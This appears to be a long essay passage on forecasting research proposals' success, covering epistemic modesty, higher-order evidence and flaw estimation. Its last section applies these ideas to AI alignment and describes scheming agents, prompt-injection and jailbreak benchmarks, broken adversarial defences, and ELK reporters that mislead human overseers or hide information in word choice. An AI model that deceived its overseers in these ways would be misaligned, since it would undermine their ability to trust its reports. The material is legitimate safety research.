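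Van Fraassen defends his principle even in the case of Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will convince him to steer for the rocks. Van Fraassen argues that an opinion a person holds only because he has lost control of his judgment is not really his own, so the principle doesn't cover it. Briggs instead restricts the principle, so that it holds without adjustment only if the person is certain that she will update correctly on true evidence. Otherwise she should take her expected later credence and subtract the amount by which she expects it to exceed what the evidence supports. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) adds a backward-looking principle to deal with forgetting and other changes for the worse.

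Briggs's correction is easy to apply. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and you know he can convince you completely either way. If you learn that he will leave you certain it landed heads, your credence in heads now should be 95%, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he is guessing and happens to be right. Similarly, a researcher about to hear a brilliant speaker present a proposal may expect to leave 60% confident that it will work. If she thinks such speakers usually add 15 points that their evidence doesn't justify, she should treat the 60% as 45%.

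The exception that matters most for research is a case Briggs takes from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but he knows that most scientists in his position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. According to Briggs, the scientist should lower his credence now if he expects true, non-misleading evidence against the hypothesis and expects to respond to it correctly. An opposing view is that he should stand by his hypothesis until the evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is different from having it.

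Briggs's answer is better. The other scientists' record is evidence, even though this scientist doesn't yet know the specific objection that will defeat his hypothesis. He should lower his credence only as far as that record justifies. If there is an 80% chance that his credence will fall to 1% and a 20% chance that it will rise to 90%, it should now be about 19%.

### Believing each step and doubting the whole

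A researcher can also expect a flaw without doubting any particular step. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has checked every statement in his book and believes each one. Readers found mistakes in all his earlier books, so he also believes that this book contains at least one. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

Treating beliefs as probabilities removes the contradiction. If the book has 20 statements, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The author can therefore be confident in every statement and still think the book is 64% likely to contain an error.

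A plan with 20 necessary steps has the same 36% chance of containing no errors, but an error matters much more because the plan fails if any step fails, whereas a book with one false statement may still be excellent. Someone who reads through the plan, reasonably believes that each step will work and concludes that the whole plan will work is probably wrong.

The 36% is correct only if the steps are independent and the estimate avoids the errors that come with multiplying stages. The chance that all 20 steps hold is 95% if they hold or fail together, and zero if their failures never overlap, so that exactly one step fails every time. The researcher should ask what the steps have in common before worrying about whether a step deserves 95% or 97%.

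Philosophers disagree about what the paradox implies about belief. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) takes it to show that combining several uncertain conclusions into one is unreliable, and he accepts that a rational person may have inconsistent beliefs. Others try to avoid the inconsistency. In *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, Jacquette indexes the author's two claims separately, so that the author doesn't assert and deny the same thing.

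In the closely related lottery paradox, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose, though she knows that one will win. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* proposes rules for reasoning with conclusions that later information can overturn, and these rules treat the two paradoxes differently. One obvious difference is that the ticket holder relies only on the odds, whereas the author has checked each statement.

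A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she needs a probability for the whole plan and can estimate it without deciding what counts as belief. The dispute has more to do with how she should work. She can reasonably treat step 12 as true while working on step 13, as long as she doesn't treat the whole plan as true when deciding how much money to risk on it.

### Expecting flaws without expecting failure

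A long proposal can be almost certain to contain mistakes and still be likely to work. Suppose proposals of its kind have three undiscovered flaws on average, and each flaw has a one-in-five chance of being fatal. If flaws arise independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of having none is *e* raised to minus the average. The chance that this proposal has no flaws is *e*⁻³, or 5%. But it has only 0.6 fatal flaws on average, so the chance that it has no fatal flaws is *e*⁻⁰·⁶, or 55%.

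The estimate therefore depends heavily on the share of flaws that are fatal. The chance of having no fatal flaw would rise to 74% if one in ten flaws were fatal, and fall to 22% if half were. A critic who says "there must be something wrong with it" is probably right, but has said little about whether the proposal will work.

The figures also change if flaws cluster in some proposals. If half of all proposals are careful and have no flaws, while the other half are careless and average six, the overall average is still three. But only about half of the proposals have any flaw, and 65% have no fatal one.

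It can take a year or more to learn whether a flaw is fatal. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, after seven years of work. That summer a colleague checking the manuscript asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. He spent about a year trying to repair the argument and came close to giving up. In September 1994 he saw that a method he had abandoned years earlier would fix the problem. Most of the original argument was sound, but during that year nobody could know whether it would lead to a proof.

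In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border always differ. His proof relied on chains of regions in two alternating colours. He swapped the two colours along a chain to free a colour for a region next to it. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed that in one case Kempe had swapped two chains at once, and that the swaps could interfere with each other.

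Nobody could patch that case, so the proof failed as written. But Heawood used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are always enough. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they kept Kempe's general strategy and replaced his few cases with more than a thousand, which they checked by computer. The flaw was fatal if Kempe's basic idea was the short argument he published, but later mathematicians repaired it after 97 years if the idea was his general strategy. Anyone forecasting whether a proposal will survive its flaws therefore has to decide beforehand how much can change before it becomes a different proposal.

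Both cases are famous because something good came of them, so they don't show how often people manage to repair a flawed proof. The many failed attempts on P versus NP suggest that most flawed proofs can't be repaired. Anyone judging a proposal has to use the field's own record to estimate what share of flaws are fatal.

### When the argument itself may be unsound

The calculations so far concern flaws in a proposal. A forecast can also be wrong because the argument behind it has a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in estimates of catastrophic risk. When an expert calculates the probability of an event X, they point out, the result is really the probability of X if the argument A is sound. The full probability is

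P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

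Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety study put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues note that the study needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, far higher than the calculated risk.

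The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and reached the same conclusion, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues recommend looking for errors in three places: the background theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it left out radioactive heat, which nobody yet knew about. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999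 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A reviewer who checks only the calculations can miss errors in the theory or the model.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, similarly distinguishes the confidence an argument gives from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the argument being wrong. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. Alexander argues that any doubt about the model should pull a person's estimate back toward what they believed before seeing it, such as 50%, because a flawed model gives them no reason to change that belief. This is his answer to the objection that a flawed model's figure is as likely to be too low as too high. By the same reasoning, an argument that is 99% likely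 to be sound can make an event at most a hundred times less probable than it seemed before, whatever number the argument produces.

The correction is small when the argument is strong and the probability is moderate. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that moves from 10% to 10.001%. Arguments for research proposals are much less reliable, so here the correction can be large. Suppose a proposal comes with an argument that, if sound, gives it a 90% chance of working. The researcher is 60% sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, she gives the proposal 5%, since a treatment can work for reasons its inventor got wrong. The formula gives

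0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%

She needs to justify her 60% confidence that the argument is sound. If only 5% of proposals in her field work, and those with sound arguments work 90% of the time, then at most 5.6% of proposals can have sound arguments, however convincing they look. As with fatal flaws, she could get from there to 60% only by catching about 96% of the unsound ones. If she catches 80%, she should be only 23% sure that this one is sound. The 23% assumes that sound arguments account for all the field's successes, so the second term of the formula is zero and the proposal has about a 20% chance of working. That is close to the 21% she got from a clean examination because she is using almost the same information.

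### Estimating what the reviewers missed

An earlier example allowed a 30% chance that a list of five claims was missing something fatal. Two people can estimate such a figure by reviewing the proposal separately and comparing their lists.

Suppose the first reviewer finds eight flaws, the second finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's eight, which suggests that he catches about half of all flaws. If his six are half of the total, there are 12. In general,

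estimated total = (first reviewer's flaws × second reviewer's flaws) / flaws both found

The two lists contain ten different flaws, so about two more remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

If each unseen flaw has a one-in-five chance of being fatal, the proposal has 0.4 unseen fatal flaws on average and a 33% chance of at least one. That is close to the 30% in the earlier example. The researcher has to estimate the one-in-five chance from other proposals, because she would have abandoned this one if any of its ten known flaws had been fatal.

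The method assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every flaw is equally easy for a given reviewer to find, that both lists contain only real flaws, and that somebody can tell when two differently worded comments describe the same problem. The second assumption is usually false. Easy flaws appear on both lists, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. If the proposal had another dozen flaws that neither reviewer could detect, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 12. The seven omissions that every AI system missed in Litvak's test were flaws of this kind. Two reviewers who trained together, or two AI models with similar training, will therefore tend to give an estimate that is too low.

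Reviewers with different specialities can instead make the estimate too high. If a statistician finds only statistical flaws and a biologist only biological ones, their lists may barely overlap even if together they have found every flaw. The formula would then give a high estimate of the number of unseen flaws.

Small numbers add more uncertainty. If the two lists had shared three flaws instead of four, the estimated total would be 16, with five unseen, and the chance of an unseen fatal flaw would be 63%. If they had shared five, the estimated total would be fewer than ten, with less than one unseen. The estimate is best treated as a rough guide to whether another reviewer is worthwhile, and as a minimum when the reviewers think alike.

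### Discounting twice for the same flaws

Once the researcher has estimated a 33% chance of an unseen fatal flaw, whether she should reduce her forecast by a third depends on where the forecast came from.

If she got her estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps she listed, the reduction is right, because the product leaves out everything she didn't list. In the earlier example with five claims, the reduction lowers the estimate from 59% to about 40%.

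If she started from the field's base rate, she would be wrong to reduce her estimate again for undiscovered flaws. The 95% of proposals that failed include those that failed because of problems nobody had foreseen. When she gives a proposal that passes her examination a 21% chance of working, she is already assuming that 79% of such proposals will fail because of flaws she missed. Cutting 21% by a third, to 14%, would count those flaws twice. She would make the same mistake if she lowered the 21% because her colleague will probably find a fatal flaw.

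Lowering the estimated chance of success further is justified when the base rate counts successes that may not last. For example, Bernstein's record of cryptographic designs ends in November 2023, so someone forecasting whether a new design will stay unbroken for 30 years has to allow for later attacks.

The two methods now give her 40% and 21% for the same proposal, and averaging them would hide the disagreement. The first figure would fall to 21% if she put the chance of an unlisted fatal problem at about 65% instead of 33%. The second would rise to 40% if she caught 92% of fatal flaws instead of 80%, and the test on old proposals would show whether she catches that many. She can check whether her list is missing something by asking a reviewer from another field to write a list of requirements before seeing hers.

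## Whether a poor general record should overrule your own analysis

Every estimate so far has depended on the researcher's own judgement, since she chose the reference class, listed the steps and estimated how many flaws she misses. If most people in her position are wrong about their proposals, she may be wrong in these judgements too. Some people conclude that she should give her own analysis little or no special weight, a position called epistemic modesty. Their opponents reply that following this advice would mean dismissing good ideas along with bad ones.

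### Why feeling convinced proves little

People with bad proposals usually find their own reasons convincing. Suppose 100 researchers each have a proposal, and five of the proposals will work. If those five researchers and 90 of the others are convinced that their own proposals will work, only five of the 95 convinced researchers are right. Learning that a researcher is convinced therefore raises the chance that her proposal will work from 5% to about 5.3%.

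A careful search that finds nothing can also mislead. In 2007 Hanson described doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure he had tried a piece in every possible place and was tempted to conclude that the box had missing or extra pieces. He rejected the idea because that many missing or extra pieces seemed unlikely, and in the end one piece was missing and none were extra. When he was learning to program, he would check his code, find no errors and suspect the computer, but the mistake was almost always his.

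Hanson also quoted a finding from Kahneman and Lovallo's article that people who say they are 99% sure of an answer are typically right about 80% of the time. They don't show this overconfidence when asked afterwards how many questions they got right. A researcher may likewise be better at estimating how many of her last ten favourite proposals worked than at judging her current one.

### The case for deferring to others

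In a 2017 essay, Gregory Lewis, who studies biological risks, defended a very strong form of modesty. He argued that on almost any question, a person should adopt the balance of opinion among people who can judge it at least as well as she can, and give her own opinion no more weight than that of any one equally good judge.

He imagines that Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They are equally good judges and have told each other all their reasons, but Adam still thinks the probability is 80% and Beatrice thinks it is 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either judge. Over thousands of similar cases, this would be more accurate than leaning towards one judge. Adam also knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, so he should say 60% too. If he moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves seems convincing,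 he counts the leaves twice, since they were already his reason for saying 80%.

Lewis accepts that some people judge better than others. He compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, because someone who has read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. A critic can't justify overruling the experts merely by showing that they are biased, because she may be equally biased and know less. If she has new evidence, Lewis wants her to predict what the experts would think after seeing it, and then show it to them.

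The oak example works because Adam and Beatrice have the same evidence. When two reviewers with independent blind spots each pass a proposal and give it a 21% chance, averaging their estimates leaves the chance at 21%, but combining them with Bayes's rule raises it to 57%. If nobody else has examined a new proposal, Lewis suggests asking whether many equally reasonable people would agree with you if they did.

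It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. Lewis writes that in the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that vastly more powerful explosives were coming, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have predicted them. A person needed to understand something about the question to know that physicists were the right people to ask. Lewis concedes that in such cases, choosing the experts starts to look like taking an inside view.

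He also recognises that if everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything. He proposes that each person keep two estimates, one based on her own reading of the evidence and one that also takes account of everybody else's views. She should usually tell other people the first. If Beatrice averages her 40% with Adam's 80% and announces 60%, anyone who then averages her answer with Adam's will give Adam's opinion three-quarters of the weight instead of half.

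### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky argues against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when individuals can do better than experts and institutions, but he accepts the outside view for everyday plans. He cites a 2002 study of Christmas shopping. People who described their shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so thinking through the details had made the forecasts worse.

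Yudkowsky thinks the record is a good guide here because shopping trips run late for much the same reasons every year. When the causes differ from case to case, he thinks a good theory of how something works will usually give better forecasts than the record. His example is an entrepreneur whose product he disguises as "Snowshoes". The entrepreneur assumed his company would grow no larger than the average firm selling a related product, "Flippers". But people used Snowshoes for a different purpose, and Yudkowsky thought the man had failed to ask who would buy them and why because he was relying on the comparison. Yudkowsky admits his account is biased, and he doesn't report what happened to the company, so the story only illustrates his view.

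When past cases differ this much, each side in a dispute can pick the ones that suit it, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". For instance, the developer of an antibody for head injuries might cite the success rate of antibodies, while a critic might cite the failures of drugs for head injuries. They can make progress only by asking why the earlier drugs failed and whether the antibody would fail for the same reasons.

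His most general argument is against a principle he calls Rule M, for modesty. Many people think they reason unusually well, and most of them also think they differ from the others who believe this. Under Rule M, each of them must estimate her own reliability from the group's average and ignore anything that sets her apart, because the others would also say they were different.

Yudkowsky argues that Rule M has absurd results. If about a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming, then under the rule you should assign a 33% chance to being asleep now. The first superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because everyone who had previously claimed such intelligence was deluded. The rule goes wrong because it ignores relevant evidence, and probability theory requires people to use all the evidence they have. Someone who is awake can know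 that he is awake, even if a dreamer can't tell that he is dreaming.

Rule M would also mislead the 100 authors. Suppose an outside laboratory has replicated the pilot experiments of 20 of them, and four of their proposals will work. An author in this group should give her proposal a 20% chance. Under Rule M she would stay near 5%, because the other 80 authors also believe they have good evidence.

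### Does a moderate version escape?

Lewis's position is less extreme than Rule M because it lets people consider expertise and track records. Yudkowsky was not writing only about Lewis. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one reader worried that people would assume Yudkowsky's "modest epistemology" meant only Lewis's strong version.

A moderate rule would let a person use any trait that other people can check and that has distinguished good judgements from bad ones in the past. Under this rule, an author whose pilot has been successfully repeated can put her proposal's chance of success at 20%. Her conviction also counts, but only enough to raise the estimate from 5% to 5.3%. The superintelligent machine could prove what it was by solving problems no human had solved, which a deluded patient could not do.

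The dream case is harder, because a dreamer can also dream that somebody has checked. The moderate rule therefore has to allow some evidence that only one person can see, such as a detailed memory of the past hour. A crank can then appeal to private evidence too. Yudkowsky accepts this, since he thinks people can misuse any rule of reasoning. The problem is small for research proposals, because an author can almost always give her evidence to somebody else to check.

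It is less clear whether the traits Yudkowsky relies on pass the test. He expects to reason better than most people partly because he knows Bayes's rule and has practised abandoning bad beliefs. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, a review of the book, Hanson (2017) objected that Yudkowsky gives no evidence that such traits make people more reliable in practice, or reliable enough to justify the disagreements he recommends. Yudkowsky's best guide to whom to trust came from experience. He once spent two months writing a lesson that his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise, and the lesson failed. He now hesitates to disagree with her when she has heard his reasons and still thinks he is wrong.

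Hanson thought most of *Inadequate Equilibria* did an excellent job of explaining how experts in badly designed institutions can give poor advice, and Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* also praised the book's account of failing bureaucracies. But Hanson did not think this showed that readers could tell which of two disagreeing experts was right. *Comment on SSC's review of Inadequate Equilibria* replies that the chapters on institutions show readers how to learn when to trust the experts in a particular field and when to trust themselves. That helps a researcher find topics that experts have neglected, but she would still need other evidence that she judges those topics better than the experts do.

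Yudkowsky's claims are also narrower than his tone suggests. He tells readers to expect that years of effort will let them substantially improve on what civilisation knows at most twice in a lifetime. A researcher who expects this of every proposal she writes expects it far more often than he does.

Arguments from both sides of this debate point to the record of the method behind an analysis. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character points out that engineers succeed by calculating in detail, and another answers that people trust these calculations because such calculations have worked many times before. Hanson argues in *Are Meta Views Outside Views?* that anyone who prefers an inside view because inside views do well on certain topics is relying on an outside view of methods. Calculating the load on a bridge has a good record, but predicting from a plausible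 mechanism that a drug will help patients has a poor one, since most drugs that reach human trials had a plausible mechanism and failed.

*The Outside View isn’t magic* argues that a bad record is mainly useful for revealing that a researcher's model is incomplete or that she is biased. If her analysis gives a proposal a 60% chance of working and similar proposals work 5% of the time, she should look for the reason for the gap, which may be a cause of failure she left out or a real advantage that the earlier proposals lacked.

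### An argument about one organisation's chances

In 2013 the same dispute arose over a real project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found, was trying to work out how to build advanced AI that would be good for humanity. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a LessWrong user asked what that estimate was based on and what counted as success.

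Yudkowsky replied that success meant building such an AI, but that he would not consider his work wasted if others later used it. The chance of success differed greatly between these two standards. One participant thought MIRI had little chance of solving the problem, but that if the future turned out well, the chance that its work would prove valuable was more than 10%, and perhaps 50%.

When people asked how likely success was, Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate it. He thought people should focus on the problem itself, because this lets them learn more and use opportunities that arise. He thought whether you could stand out from a reference class was the wrong question. He also said he knew of no even-handed rule that would dismiss MIRI's chances without also dismissing Google's and Apple's.

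Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, answered that forecasters can do much better than a crude reference class by using data on founders' experience, the success rates of repeat founders, and the opinions of leading investors. He thought such a forecast would have given Apple a medium chance of doing well and a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of becoming enormous. Google's founders committed to the company only after they had a commercially valuable algorithm. Shulman added that Yudkowsky had chosen both companies because he knew they had succeeded, and that most people who reason in this heroic way do not achieve heroic feats.

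Shulman had the better argument about probability. Apple's success refutes a rule that gives unusual companies no chance, but it is compatible with a forecast of 1 in 1,000, since thousands of people start companies. Shulman's method also allows high estimates when the evidence is good. Another commenter in the thread recalled that Mark Zuckerberg stood out even before Facebook for his intelligence, ambition and achievements in programming and business. Yudkowsky's advice to concentrate on the problem is mostly about how to work, rather than how likely the work is to succeed.

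Commenters in the thread also disagreed about which reference class Yudkowsky belonged in. Wei Dai observed that AI researchers generally don't believe their own work is harmful, so Yudkowsky's confidence that his was harmless should not reassure anyone. Paul Crowley thought it odd to put someone working on making AI benevolent in the same class as people who assumed AI would turn out benevolent on its own. Dai replied that he usually compared Yudkowsky to philosophers who think they have solved a problem, whose solutions nearly always turn out to be wrong or at least incomplete.

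Shulman suggested a test that would avoid this argument. Independent experts would compare the results of MIRI's workshops with the work of other AI researchers, as far as possible without knowing who had produced it. If MIRI proved many times more productive, Shulman would admit that his view was badly wrong. Yudkowsky objected that academics reject even good ideas unless the evidence is overwhelming. His objection is a reason to choose the judges carefully, but without a test like this, outsiders could rely only on Yudkowsky's confidence.

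### Evidence that you may have reasoned badly

Philosophers study a simpler version of the problem that involves only one person. Higher-order evidence is evidence about whether someone has reasoned well, rather than about the question itself. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) apply the idea to cross-examination, where a lawyer may attack a witness's reliability instead of contradicting the testimony.

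David Christensen describes a hospital doctor who has settled on a diagnosis when a nurse tells her that she has been awake for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms haven't changed, but the doctor should be less confident until she has checked her reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) describes a similar case in which a pilot, Aisha, correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be short of oxygen, which can impair her reasoning without her noticing. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

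Christensen thinks Aisha has to set her calculation aside and ask how reliable someone in her condition is. Otherwise she could argue that her reasoning must be fine because she concluded that she has enough fuel and her gauges show that she does. Someone on the ground with the same readings could stay confident, because the warning is only about Aisha's condition.

Suppose a researcher finds no fatal flaw in her own proposal and, assuming that she catches 80% of such flaws, gives it a 21% chance of working. She then learns that authors catch only 30% of the fatal flaws in their own work. Unless she has evidence that she does better than other authors, she should lower her estimate to 7%. She can then ask somebody else to examine the proposal.

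Some philosophers doubt that ordinary Bayesian methods can handle higher-order evidence. This would be a serious problem if Hedden and Dorst are right that almost all evidence is partly higher-order. Elmitt (2026) answers that the worry rests on confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence. The researcher avoids much of the difficulty by treating her own verdict as a measurement with a known error rate.

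Thomas Kelly objects that setting reasons aside makes it too easy to be rational. Someone who botched her analysis could hear the warning, adjust her confidence, and end up as rational as someone who made no mistakes. Christensen replies that the person who got every step right is still more rational overall. In Kelly's later "total evidence view", what a person should believe depends on both her original evidence and the evidence about her reliability. So a researcher with an excellent argument may stay more confident than one with a weak argument, even if both hear the same bad news about authors. But both will think their argument is excellent, so they need someone else to assess it.

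Brian Weatherson asks whether a judgement "screens off" its grounds, meaning that once you know the judgement, the reasons behind it tell you nothing more:

P(works, given the verdict and the reasons) = P(works, given the verdict)

Weatherson denies that a verdict always replaces the reasons for it. If it did, a further judgement about the verdict could replace the verdict, and so on without end. His view fits how people use reviews. A colleague who knows only that the researcher passed a proposal, and that she catches 80% of fatal flaws, should give it a 21% chance of working. If her notes show that she measured how much of the drug reaches the injured tissue, he should go higher, and if she skipped that check, he should go lower. When she weighs her own verdict, she should likewise use the detection rate for the checks she actually made.

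In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) goes further and argues that a belief can stay rational despite strong evidence that the reasoning behind it was flawed. Suppose one correct rule requires Aisha to believe what her gauges support, and another requires her to drop a belief when she has evidence of impaired reasoning. The rules conflict, so she needs a third to decide between them, and if she has evidence that she misapplied the third, she needs a fourth. Either the rules go on forever, or some rule still applies despite evidence that she has applied it badly. If one rule can do this, the first rule might too. Conee's *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* and Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* defend the opposing view.

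Even if Lasonen-Aarnio is right, her argument is little use to a researcher. She accepts that people who ignore evidence of their own errors are being unreasonable, because the habit tends to lead them away from the truth. Her argument also applies only to people who reasoned correctly. Among the 95 convinced authors, the 90 with bad proposals would be just as ready to invoke it, and a forecaster could not tell them from the other five.

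Several philosophers who resist higher-order defeat think Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. A researcher in the same position would say, "This will work, but my evidence probably doesn't show that it will." Sophie Horowitz argues that this combination is usually irrational. If it were acceptable for one proposal, a researcher could do the same for ten, count all ten predictions as correct because she believes each proposal will work, and conclude that her judgement is excellent without seeing any results.

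Horowitz allows exceptions, and an unmarked clock shows how one can arise. Chloe sees the minute hand near where the 4 would be, but can't tell its exact position. Suppose her eyesight justifies giving a 60% probability to the true minute and 20% to each of its neighbours. The hand is at 20 minutes past, so she gives minute 20 a probability of 60%. If the hand were at 19 or 21, she would be justified in giving minute 20 only 20%. Weighting the three possibilities by their probabilities, she expects the justified figure for minute 20 to be 44%, yet she is right to give it 60%.

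Chloe can hold both figures because she can work out exactly how her evidence would mislead her about what she ought to believe. A researcher rarely knows that much about a proposal. If she thinks a proposal has a 60% chance of working but that her evidence probably justifies only 20%, she should lower her estimate.

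## Applying the method to new ideas for aligning AI

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that understand more than the people supervising them. Most proposals are meant for AI far more capable than today's, so nobody has yet been able to try them on such a system. A researcher judging a drug can use the share of earlier drugs that won approval as a base rate, but the final goal of alignment has no earlier cases from which to calculate one.

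*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a plan that runs into this problem. AI agents and people together work out how to align the next generation of agents, which then helps with the generation after it. At each step they have to give a calibrated probability that the next agent is not scheming, i.e. hiding aims its developers would reject. Unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained, a team that wrongly clears a scheming agent may never find out, and that agent will then help judge its successor.

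Smaller claims are easier to score. Researchers can check whether a method makes today's models lie less, or whether it survives a determined attack.

### Counts from today's models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods for ten known failures of language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each method, an agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The program combined three to five tests, and a method had to improve the results on every test to score above zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

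For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. On three of the seven, no human proposal both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The best AI-written method beat the best human one on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The winning scores will also be somewhat too high, because picking the top scorer favours methods that got lucky, just as it does when a funder picks its favourite proposal.

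The winning methods still worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but this depended on scoring the teams on several tests at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model is processing), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a single test, all improved on their own test, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to the others. A proposal is therefore much more likely to improve a benchmark than to reduce the failure that the benchmark is meant to measure.

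In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model reached 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Of the study's trials, this one came closest to one generation of models aligning the next. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were nearly equal in ability, and the audit covered only the ten failures that the researchers already knew how to measure.

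Counting successful projects can be misleading, because a project can succeed as research even when the method it tests fails. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports on four ideas that an autonomous AI system tried to turn into papers. Three failed early, and the only one it completed was in AI alignment. One reviewer praised that paper for showing why a plausible detection method fails.

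The worst figures come from researchers who attack published defences. In four studies between 2017 and 2025, Nicholas Carlini and various colleagues tested 44 defences against adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. They fully or partly broke 42 of them.

### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows. The contest produced a rare count of untested alignment ideas.

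In the contest's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. They hope it will become a direct translator, which answers from the information in the predictor's internal state. It could instead become a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers on every training case. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator would answer no and the human simulator would answer yes, but people watching the video couldn't tell which kind of reporter was answering.

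Under the rules in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 by handling every counterexample published so far, even if the judges could break it with a new one. A proposal that the judges had not considered could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to break. An early round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

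The contest received 197 proposals, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The judges awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About 16% of the proposals won a prize, and none won the $50,000 prize.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with a task, since true answers should be more useful than a simulated person's guesses. The judges replied that a reporter could encode useful information in its choice of words while giving false answers. Some entrants blocked this by allowing only a few answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. The judges then imagined a reporter that encoded the information in details nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded prizes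 to the improved versions.

Other entries went through the same process:

| Idea | Why it might favour honest answers | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | A simulated person gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same | The reporter chooses at random among the situations that fit the video |
| Penalise abrupt changes of answer when the world has barely changed | A simulated person changes the answer suddenly once the thief is too fast for the camera | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large meaning |
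| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression could remove the details needed to guess what a person would believe | The best compression may itself work by simulating a person |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each step is small enough to keep the reporter honest | A predictor may adopt a new way of modelling the world, with no small step leading to it |

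The first idea earned only honourable mentions, because the judges had already published its counterexample. The other three won prizes.

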